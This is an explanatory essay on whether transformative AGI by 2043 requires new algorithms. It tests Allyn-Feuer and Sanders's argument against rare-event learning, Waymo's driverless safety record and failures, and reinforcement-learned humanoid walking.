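# Does transformative AGI by 2043 need new algorithms, and how likely are they to be found?

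## What is said to be missing, and what would count as a breakthrough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across the whole range of their abilities. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about whether current methods are enough. Almost all leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Some researchers expect these networks to take over most human work, given more data, more computation and steady refinement. Others think the networks lack a way of learning that people and animals have, and that somebody has to invent it first.

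A detailed case that something is missing came from an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy (2023), an American grant-making organisation. The contest opened on March 10, 2023 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), and one of its two questions was how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who wrote in a personal capacity. They multiplied the probabilities of ten events, each conditional on the ones before it. They gave the first event, the invention of the algorithms, a 60% chance, and were reluctant to go higher because of what they claimed neural networks had failed to do.

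### Nearly all work, at $25 an hour, by 2043

The contest question concerned AI that developers could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that AGI is hard to define and accepted essays on related concepts such as human-level AI, because its staff cared mainly about the danger from advanced systems. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the definition literally and call AI that meets it "transformative AGI", to distinguish it from weaker systems also called AGI.

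They take transformative AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work. "Even half would not count," they write. The AI must do this work for $25 an hour, which has to cover running it, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the training cost. They deliberately chose a high figure, above the 90th percentile of human labour income, so that the argument would not depend on small disagreements about wages. The systems must already be at work at scale by 2043, so a convincing prototype or a steep trend would not be enough.

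This target would exclude self-driving vehicles that replaced every professional driver. It would also exclude a machine as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote best-selling books, if it took a very large amount of computing power to run, and robots that could do most manual labour but cost more than low-paid workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are pessimistic about the strict target, but they are fairly optimistic about AI and think some such things may well exist by 2043.

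The requirement that is hard for algorithms to meet is "nearly all". A company can spend ten years and several billion dollars automating one lucrative job, but nobody can repeat that for thousands of jobs before 2043. A method that needs that much time and money for each job would therefore not be enough, even if it worked every time.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the result on. A photograph goes in at one end as a list of pixel values, and a guess such as "cat" comes out at the other. At first the weights are random, so the guesses are no better than chance.

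Training changes the network's weights. The training program compares the network's outputs on a batch of examples with the right answers and computes a single number, the error, from the difference. For each weight, it then calculates the slope, which is how the error would change if that weight increased slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The set of slopes is called the gradient, and the procedure is called gradient descent. No one specifies which features the network should detect. In an image model, the first layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

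A language model needs few labels from people because it trains on ordinary text, where the right answer is the next word. A large network trained this way on broad data can serve as a base for many tasks, and researchers call it a foundation model.

For some skills, such as walking, nobody can write down the correct muscle movement for each instant. Reinforcement learning handles these by trial and error. The system receives a reward when things go well, and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. This takes a huge number of attempts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, played 44 million games in nine hours. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that this was possible because a move takes almost no time when the game runs inside a computer, and a short function can determine who won.

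A car on a real road has neither advantage. Each action takes real time, and the car may learn that an action was bad by colliding with something. An AI can practise cheaply and much faster in a simulator, which is a computer model of the task. But the practice is only as good as the model. A simulator for driving has to contain realistic pedestrians, so building one requires knowing how pedestrians behave, which is a large part of what the car needs to learn.

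In 2023, "current methods" meant deep neural networks that learn by gradient descent, through prediction on large datasets and through reinforcement learning. The term still means broadly the same thing.

### Good on average, bad at the edges

Gradient descent lowers the error averaged over the training examples, which works well when the examples matter about equally. Driving examples don't matter equally, because most miles are uneventful and the car's safety depends on rare events, called edge cases. Each kind of edge case is unlikely, but there are so many kinds that a driver regularly meets one.

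Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the difficulty into mathematics. At each step, training estimates the gradient by averaging over n examples. Suppose that only a share ρ of them is critical, and that the uneventful ones, on average, push the weights in no direction at all. They still add random noise. Now compare the ordinary estimate with one that sets the contribution of every uneventful example to zero. Both give the right gradient on average, but their scatter differs:

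variance of the ordinary estimate ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the critical-only estimate

If one example in a million is critical, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least a million times larger. Because variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, ordinary training would need at least a million times as many for the same precision. The proof assumes that the size of an example's gradient doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng find this plausible particularly at the beginning of training, when the weights are still close to random, so the million is better read as a rough indication of scale. They add that most research on unbalanced data deals with images at ratios of around 100 to 1. In driving, the ratio can be a million to 1.

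The obvious remedy is to train only on the critical events, and Liu and Feng propose a version of this, but someone must first decide which events are critical. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn which manoeuvres worked. No list of critical events is ever complete, either. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues, in the case of cameras and other sensors, that the road is too open an environment for engineers to anticipate every rare case, and that the training data may lack some of them entirely. It adds that some rare cases are easy, and that some hard ones have little to do with learning. For example, a single type of sensor may never detect a pedestrian who is almost wholly hidden, however good the algorithm is.

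Medicine has the same problem with rare diseases, but Kevin Fischer, who built AI products for radiology and whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote, says that a radiologist needs to see only one example of an obscure condition to recognise it later. This is called sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Fischer's remark illustrates the kind of learning that people say the networks lack, though one practitioner's remark does not establish how large the human advantage is.

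### The argument from easy tasks

AGI is a very hard problem, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their argument on how well AI was doing in 2023 on problems that ought to be far easier.

They found that Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots, had relied on explicit control algorithms during its thirty years of work. Robots controlled by a single neural network had only just begun to walk, and only after long practice in an accurate simulator. An ant walks with 250,000 neurons and almost no practice. The OpenWorm project had a complete wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons, yet its simulated worm could neither crawl nor eat. Self-driving companies had spent about $100 billion without affecting the taxi job market. Radiologists regularly used AI tools, and job advertisements for radiologists were increasing. As a further sign of unreliability, they also cited a chatbot for people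 with eating disorders, which the charity behind it had to switch off within days of launch because it gave harmful advice. The charity said it had not seen such advice in thousands of test conversations.

Walking, driving and radiology are large markets, so a shortage of money or effort does not explain AI's delay in them. Driving and radiology even have abundant training data. The paper's inference is that the fault must lie in the method: "Something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side." Most jobs offer much worse conditions. The paper's example is a summer camp counsellor, for whose work hardly any training data exists.

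The argument is weakest where it infers from slow progress that an algorithm is missing. For driving and radiology, much of the evidence is that drivers and radiologists still had jobs, but employment depends on prices, rules and habits as well as on what software can do. Fischer himself complains that hospitals restrict access to their data, and he doubts that there is a viable path to adoption under American regulation, which a better algorithm would not change. According to the paper, Boston Dynamics used no deep networks, so its thirty years of work are poor evidence about the limits of such networks. OpenWorm is more direct evidence of a gap in knowledge, though the gap could as easily be in what is known about worms as in algorithms.

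The two also hedge in a footnote, saying they would not be surprised by commercial success for self-driving cars within the decade, or by a language model far more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023. Whether a solved case refutes them therefore depends on how somebody solved it.

### Three tests for a solved task

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders never name the missing algorithm, but they do describe what it would achieve. It would deal gracefully with edge cases, and it would let developers build AI for many different tasks without ideal conditions. By ideal conditions they mean giant datasets about the task, accurate simulations of it, or billions of dollars and decades of engineering on it. If AI still needs such things, they write, transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043. This gives three questions to ask of any task that AI appears to have mastered:

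1. Does the system handle edge cases about as well as a competent person in the same job?
2. Did its developers manage without a giant dataset or an accurate simulator made for that task?
3. Did they manage without decades of engineering specific to that task?

The standard in the first question is a competent person's performance because people also fail in rare situations, and no human driver would meet a standard of perfection.

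The second question concerns resources made for one task. If developers can take a foundation model trained on a large part of the internet and adapt it to a new job with a modest number of examples, the giant dataset was a general resource, and its cost is spread over every job the model can do. The same should hold for simulators, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat them differently in two places. When they discuss algorithms, they treat dependence on accurate simulation as a sign that the general method is missing. In their next step, which asks how AI could learn jobs in less time than the decades people take, they list realistic simulation of those jobs as a possible solution. The two positions are consistent if the real problem is the labour of building a new simulator for every job. If someone found a way to simulate most kinds of work with little labour, practice in simulation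 would no longer count against a method.

Elapsed years are at best a rough guide to the third question, since a field may spend some of them waiting for better chips or a licence. The work needed for each new deployment is a better guide. If the second city or hospital takes nearly as much work as the first, the developers have a product but no general method.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. If cars drove safely after fifteen years of fleet data, mapping and simulation, the prediction that driving would stay unsolved would be wrong. But the claim that current methods need this much help would still stand, and the camp counsellor's job would be no closer to automation. If a broadly trained network instead learned to drive in a few weeks of practice, using techniques widely known in 2023, the claim that a method is missing would be hard to defend.

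### How big an advance, and since when

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leave open what would have to be invented, and they list this among their reasons for doubt. The gap might lie in the architecture of networks (the layout of units and connections), in the rule that turns gradients into changes of weights, in the training loop, or in the way people assemble datasets. It might also lie outside the scheme of training a network and then running it. They are not sure that it is a single thing. Some of these candidates would be much larger changes than others.

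| Size of advance | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of existing methods | More data, more computation, better tuning; the architecture and the way of learning stay the same | A larger model with a larger dataset |
| New method within deep learning | The architecture or the way of training; the system is still a many-layered network that learns by gradient descent | The transformer, the architecture behind most leading models; generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes |
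| Method outside deep learning | Learning no longer rests on gradient descent in a layered network | Hand-written rules, which deep learning has overtaken on many tasks, lie outside it; a successor would have to be something new |

The term "breakthrough" is best reserved for a new architecture or way of learning that makes possible what more data, computation and tuning of existing methods would not achieve at realistic cost. Ordinary improvements don't count, however large, but a new method can count whether it falls within deep learning or departs from it.

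Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would probably count a new invention within deep learning as a breakthrough. They are encouraged that generative adversarial networks and the transformer, both inventions of this kind, appeared within the first decade of training on graphics chips. "Something fundamental" therefore need not mean that neural networks are a dead end.

The date of comparison matters as much as the size of the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most leading models still use the transformer, so the basic architecture has changed little since 2023. Training has changed more. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and from more data and computation in initial training. Since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training, which is further training after that initial stage, and from extra computation when the model is used. The best-known result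 is the reasoning system, which writes out intermediate steps before answering and has improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

Whether reasoning training was a breakthrough is arguable. Transformers and reinforcement learning were both available in 2023, so people who bet on that year's methods can claim they were right, but so can people who bet on a new way of training, since developers used new techniques to get gains they had previously sought by making models larger. Settling this would require knowing whether a much larger model of the old kind would have reached the same skill at an affordable price, and nobody has published that experiment. As of 2026, the dispute no longer matters because reasoning training is itself a current method, and the remaining question is what current systems still fail at. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December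 2025, says they make false statements and have trouble with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. It calls their abilities "jagged" because they excel on hard tests but struggle with some basic tasks.

The claim that current methods are enough for AGI can't be tested unless "current" refers to a fixed date. Each invention becomes a current method, so one person can say every year that current methods suffice, while another points to the remaining problems and says every year that something is missing. The test also depends on how large the missing advance is supposed to be. Each task that a neural network masters counts against the claim that AGI needs something beyond deep learning, whatever technique made the difference, but it may support the narrower claim that the networks of 2023 needed a new training method.

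### Any amount of computation, or a realistic amount

"Current methods cannot do this" can mean either that no amount of computation would be enough, or that the computation would be too expensive or take too long. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mean the second. They estimate a 60% chance that by 2043 there will be algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation.

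The more sweeping claim is hard to defend and close to untestable, since nobody can run the experiment with unlimited chips. The mathematics of rare events doesn't support it either. The result Liu and Feng prove doesn't rule out a network learning about a one-in-a-million case, but implies that doing so would take about a million times the resources.

When the argument is about cost, better algorithms are hard to distinguish from more computation. A training recipe that reaches the same skill with a tenth of the computation is worth as much as ten times the chips. Researchers therefore often multiply the computation used in training by the efficiency gain from better algorithms, and call the product effective compute. Enough modest gains of this sort could bring a task within reach without any breakthrough. It also becomes unclear where one of the paper's steps ends and another begins. Allyn-Feuer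 and Sanders estimate that a human-level AI might cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, and they treat the necessary fall in cost as a separate step with its own probability. An algorithm that worked but was far too expensive to run could thus count as a success at the first step and a failure at the later one, or simply as an algorithm that is not good enough yet.

Experience is harder to get than computation. By Liu and Feng's figure, a fleet of self-driving cars as safe as human drivers would travel about 100 million miles on average for each fatal crash. Faster chips don't reduce the number of miles needed. The fleet's owners have to drive them, simulate them faithfully, or find a way of learning that needs fewer.

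## Self-driving cars

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose driving as a test case because they consider it "child's play" next to AGI. Yet their paper lists 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive, and grades 27 as overoptimistic and four as undecided. In 1956 General Motors expected the cars by 1976. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1965 that they would come by 1985. Eight predictions are from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who never put the date more than two years away.

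Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that their grades depend on a strict reading of the predictions. They took some to mean that self-driving cars would be widespread or on sale, and they note that a few of these might count as correct if tests and pilot taxi services were enough. Three of the four undecided predictions, for 2023, 2024 and 2025, have since come due and also failed on the strict reading. The same ambiguity affects one of Allyn-Feuer's own predictions. He lists among his successes a 2016 statement that Level 4 cars, which drive without human supervision under certain conditions, would not be commercialised or close to it by 2021, but Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

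Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed the delay to the difficulty of collecting feedback. AlphaZero could get it easily by playing inside a computer, but Waymo had to collect it on real roads with a large fleet, and after 14 years its cars, in their judgement, still drove worse than people. They also gave weight to investors' decisions. Despite the roughly $100 billion already spent, Uber and Lyft had given up their own programmes, and Ford and Volkswagen's joint venture had closed. They argued that nobody was better placed to predict success than the people funding the work, many of whom were leaving. They concluded that it was "not obvious" that AI drivers of human cost and quality would exist by 2043.

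### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, and Austin, with a small service, in 2024. It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities, including those three. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret.

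California's regulator does publish ride numbers. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That one month's total is about twice what Waymo (2023) reported for all its cities in the year up to December 2023, a little over 700,000 driverless trips.

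Hubbard also found that nearly half of the miles are driven without a passenger. This matters for the cost part of "human cost and quality", because a taxi earns nothing while it is empty. Waymo pays no driver, but it pays for sensors, charging, cleaning, depots and remote staff. Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's costs separately, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a driverless ride costs less to provide than one with a human driver.

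Waymo's cars also get help from remote "fleet response" agents, who answer the cars' requests for guidance in ambiguous situations, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. At a hearing the following month, it declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio.

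Other companies run driverless taxis, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox in the United States and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China. American rules require operators to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, so almost all the good American evidence on safety is about Waymo.

### Whether the cars are safer than people

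The most detailed study comes largely from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel, through January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers for eleven types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven types was significantly more common.

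The researchers build the human benchmark from police records and estimates of total miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each area where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. They also raise the figure for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported.

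Waymo updates the comparison using the same methods. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% rarer, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The counts below are for crashes with any reported injury.

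| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

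Rear-end collisions make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. In many of these, another driver probably hit the back of a Waymo. According to Auto Service World, an insurance-industry study found that the Waymo was the striking vehicle in only about 14% of the police-reportable crashes it examined.

These figures come from the company itself, and the most obvious possible source of bias is the correction for unreported crashes, which makes human drivers look worse. Without that correction, which means multiplying the benchmark by 0.68, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%, so most of the reduction remains. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this correction.

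The independent check came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The gap ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, on a small sample. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. This method can't show whether any company crashes less often overall, but the mix fits the finding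 that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most.

The comparison with human drivers has limits. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and no crash rate is available for sober, attentive ones because nobody records how many miles they drive. The cities in the data had no appreciable snow, and according to Quartz, the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had fewer than three over Waymo's whole distance.

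None of this carries over to self-driving systems in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while its rival Cruise crashed considerably more often. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis at the end of 2024. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In simulation and on a test track, it showed 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

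### How the car learns to drive

A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It compares what these detect with a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic signals that the company made beforehand. The map already shows the layout of each junction, so the software can focus on whatever is moving.

In the classic design, a perception network first finds the objects around the car. A prediction network then estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. Finally, a planner picks a path that avoids them, follows traffic rules and makes progress.

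Each job needs different training data. For perception, a person or a larger model has to label the objects in recorded scenes. Data for prediction is easier to get because the recording already contains the answer. The network predicts what a cyclist will do, and the prediction is compared with what the cyclist did two seconds later. Language models learn from unlabelled text in the same way. Because ordinary driving supplies this data, a large fleet is useful even when nothing goes wrong.

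Planning is the hardest part of driving to learn from recordings. A network can imitate good drivers, but good drivers seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. A small error can also take the car into a position that no recorded driver was in, where the next error is likely to be larger. Engineers therefore also train the planner in a simulator. They take a recorded scene, change the speed of an oncoming car or add a pedestrian, and reward the planner for getting through without a collision. Once the simulated car departs from the recording, the other road users have to react to it rather than replay their recorded movements, so their behaviour has to be generated by a model trained on the fleet's recordings of real people.

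This partly answers the objection that a driving simulator requires knowing how pedestrians behave. The simulator does need that knowledge, but engineers don't have to write it down, because a fleet that drives for long enough collects it. The work shifts from programming to gathering data, and that data is still specific to driving.

More recently, Waymo has moved from separately built modules towards one large foundation model that learns perception, prediction and planning together, which it then uses to train smaller networks that fit in the car. In early 2026 it also introduced a driving simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that had learned from broad video data to generate interactive scenes. Waymo adapted the model to produce the camera and lidar data that a car would receive, including in situations that no car in its fleet has encountered.

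Little of this would count as a breakthrough in the sense used here. Imitation, reinforcement learning, large networks that teach small ones, and the transformer were all current methods in 2023. The best candidate for something new is the learned simulator, which needs less building by hand because it starts from a general model. But Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in three cities by 2023, before that simulator arrived, and reported 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over its first 7 million miles (80% in the peer-reviewed version). The simulator therefore can't explain that safety record, which seems to come mostly from data, sensors, maps and a great deal of engineering. The new tools may have sped up the later expansion, but the public evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of more cars and more money.

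The comparison with Autoware weakly supports the same conclusion. Published techniques and free software are not enough to make a car drive safely. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from data and how much from unpublished methods.

### Two failures at the edges

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out the traffic lights. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

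The software was programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals correctly that day. But cars could also request confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo introduced in the early days of the service, according to Future Transport-News. When a single signal fails, only a few cars send requests, and an agent answers quickly. This time a large part of the fleet sent requests at once, the agents fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

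So the cars mostly knew what to do at each junction. The safety net failed because its designers had counted on rare events happening one at a time. The curse of rarity makes it easy to overlook that many can happen at once, since years of ordinary driving contain many broken signals and hardly any blackouts. Waymo responded by sending all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can decide more for themselves. It also changed how staff prioritise problems and trained the people who answer its emergency hotline. These changes are sensible, but people at Waymo had to work out the lesson and put it into the software, whereas a human driver would have noticed that the whole neighbourhood was dark and drawn the conclusion at the second junction.

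American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin recorded Waymo cars driving past a stopped bus about twenty times. Waymo changed the software, but the district recorded more violations afterwards, and in December the company issued a formal recall, which for these cars means another software update. Human drivers break this rule too, often knowingly, but a learner driver would know it after being told once. The Waymo case is odd because the rule is short, well known and easy to state, yet the first software change didn't fix the behaviour.

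### The comparison with a teenager

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that engineers have spent far more years teaching software to drive than anyone spends teaching a teenager. A teenager who gets fifty hours of supervised practice, about what many American states require, covers perhaps 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo describes its 270 million driverless miles as more than 300 human lifetimes of driving.

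Those miles aren't a fair measure of how much driving the system needed in order to learn, because most of them are taxi service by software that could already drive. The teenager's fifty hours understate how much learning a person needs, because by sixteen a person has spent something like 90,000 waking hours learning to see, to judge speed and distance, and to guess what other people are about to do. Driving lessons add the pedals, the mirrors and the rules. Even after those lessons, new teenage drivers crash much more often than experienced adults, and the human benchmark that Waymo beats is the average of all drivers.

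Still, the teenager's 90,000 hours were not about driving. The same hours also prepare that person to cook, look after children or stack shelves after a short introduction to each. The reply therefore comes close to describing the general learning method that AI is missing. The nearest thing in AI would be a foundation model that learned about the world from broad data and then learned to drive safely in a few dozen hours of practice. No company has publicly shown one that drives as safely as a person.

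Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also mention that people have trained orangutans, rats and goldfish to drive in a rudimentary way. This seems to me a weak part of their case, 

because machines have managed rudimentary driving for decades. The difficulty, as they say themselves, is doing it reliably, and nobody would let a goldfish run a taxi service.

### Driving against the three tests

Waymo's cars have a better injury record than the average driver in the cities where they have driven most, and that result has held up under an independent check. They must be handling a great many edge cases to achieve this. But the blackout and the school buses show that they still respond less sensibly to new situations than an ordinary competent person would, even with remote staff to help.

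Driving clearly fails the second test, because Waymo relied on recordings from its own fleet, maps of every area it serves and simulators made for driving. Only the simulator based on Genie 3 draws on a general resource. If the same base model worked equally well for warehouses and kitchens, that would weaken the case that a method is missing.

The third test is how much engineering is specific to the task. Google's project took eleven years from its start to its public launch in Phoenix, and it didn't reach four cities until 2024. It then added about ten more in less than two years. A company that had to start afresh in each city could hardly expand that fast, so much of the skill must transfer from one city to the next, though this shows transfer only within driving. The company has not disclosed how much mapping, testing and local adjustment each launch still takes.

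Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were therefore too pessimistic, at least about how well self-driving cars would drive, and the investors whose judgement they relied on pulled out too early. Their paper's explanation of why progress took so long has held up much better. Current methods produced cars that drive safely in selected cities, but only after more than a decade of work on that single task.

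## Walking and working robots

Walking is the first unsolved task that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss. The ant in their comparison uses its 250,000 neurons to walk, combine sight, touch and smell, cover many body lengths a second over rough ground and remember its route. In 2023, Boston Dynamics' robots could run parkour routines, but engineers had programmed them by hand. Tesla's Optimus, which used neural networks, struggled to shuffle across a room even though engineers had added a lot of code written for the task.

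*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) presented two small humanoid robots from Google DeepMind that played one-against-one football. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who were drafting their paper at the time, granted that no one had got more out of this model of robot. They objected that, despite all its practice in a simulator, it routinely tripped on flat ground and walked much more slowly than an animal of its size.

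In the final version of the football study, from 2024, the 51-centimetre-tall robot walked at 0.57 metres a second, against 0.20 for a hand-scripted gait on the same machine. It got up from the floor in 0.9 seconds, against 2.5 for the scripted movement. In 50 trials, it had ten seconds to get up and score. It stood up and kicked the ball every time and scored 29 goals, compared with 35 in the simulator. Cheap hardware may explain some of the gap, since the hip joints worked loose and the robot's behaviour changed as the battery ran down.

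### Practice in simulation

In these robots, a neural network controls the body. Many times a second, it receives readings from the joints and balance sensors and returns a target angle for each joint. A simpler and faster control loop then drives the motors towards those targets. The network learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the sum of several terms, some of which reward moving at the requested speed and staying upright, while others penalise wasted energy or strain on the knees.

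A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over immediately, and a real robot would break long before it had fallen often enough for the network to learn. Engineers therefore train the network in a physics simulator that runs on graphics chips and simulates thousands of robots in parallel. Even at real-time speed, a thousand simulated robots collect a thousand hours of practice in one hour.

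Every simulator is slightly wrong. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the real sensors may report a few milliseconds late. A network that has practised in only one simulated world can come to depend on that world's errors. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot different physics. If φ stands for the settings (friction, masses, motor strength, delays), training looks for the controller π with the highest average reward over the whole range of φ:

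J(π) = average over φ of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight. The engineers only need to know a range that contains the true value of φ, because the real world is then one more variation for the controller to handle. But a gait that is safe on every floor may be needlessly cautious on most of them.

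The controller can be somewhat less cautious if it can detect the conditions it is in. Suppose it commands a knee to bend by ten degrees and the knee bends by eight. The difference gives information about the load or the motor. A network that receives its last few commands and their results as input can use this information to change the robot's gait within a fraction of a second, without any change to its weights.

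### A week outdoors without a fall

In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) used this recipe on Digit, a 1.6-metre, 45-kilogram humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics. The controller was a tiny transformer with 1.4 million weights. Its input was the last 16 pairs of readings and commands, or about a third of a second of experience at 50 commands a second.

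The team trained it in two steps. A "teacher" network first practised with complete information about the simulated world, including things that no sensor on the robot could measure. This made learning fast, but the teacher was useless outside the simulator. A "student" network then received only the sensor readings and learned by minimising

L = L_RL + λ × D(student, teacher)

The first term falls as the student earns more reward. The second measures how much the student's choice of actions differs from the teacher's. The weight λ shrinks to zero about halfway through training, so the student starts by copying and can later surpass the teacher. Students trained on both terms did better than students trained on either alone.

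The simulated ground was flat, rough or gently sloping, and had no steps. The simulator couldn't represent the closed loops of rods in Digit's legs, so the team replaced them with stiff virtual springs. Before trying the trained controllers on the real robot, they ran them in Agility's own, more accurate simulator to rule out unsafe ones.

Digit then walked over plazas, pavements, running tracks and wet grass for a week of full-day tests, and the team saw no falls. Indoors it kept its balance when they threw a large ball at it or pushed it with a stick. It also coped with a loaded rubbish bag hanging from one arm, although it normally swings its arms for balance. The controller used no cameras, so Digit sometimes walked into a step. When it caught a foot, it lifted the leg higher and faster on the next try, although it had never practised on steps and nobody had programmed the reaction.

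The team also compared their controller with Agility's own in simulation, with ten runs on each terrain. The two did about equally well on slopes, but the learned controller did better on steps and much better on loose planks. The team didn't try the real robot on the planks for fear of damaging it. A very strong pull could still bring Digit down, and it sidestepped better to the left than to the right.

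This weakens Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's claim that single neural networks had "only recently become able to achieve anything" in walking. The claim was fair when they made it, but the networks were already getting better at walking.

Later research has gone beyond blind walking. *Learning Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) and *SOLO* (2026) study humanoids that perceive the ground ahead of them, and *SOLO* aims for long walks over many kinds of terrain. *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) seeks several skills from one system, in which a network generates movements and reinforcement learning refines that network. Earlier studies that this work draws on trained humanoids to do parkour, perform kung fu moves and walk on narrow footholds. Boston Dynamics, whose hand-written control was the main example in 2023, has since added reinforcement learning to its own robots.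 A parkour run doesn't show how often a robot falls in ordinary use. Measuring that would require counting falls per kilometre over months, in places the developers did not choose.

### What walking still needs

Walking robots now handle many edge cases, but a competent person still walks better. An adult normally goes a week without falling and sees a step before kicking it.

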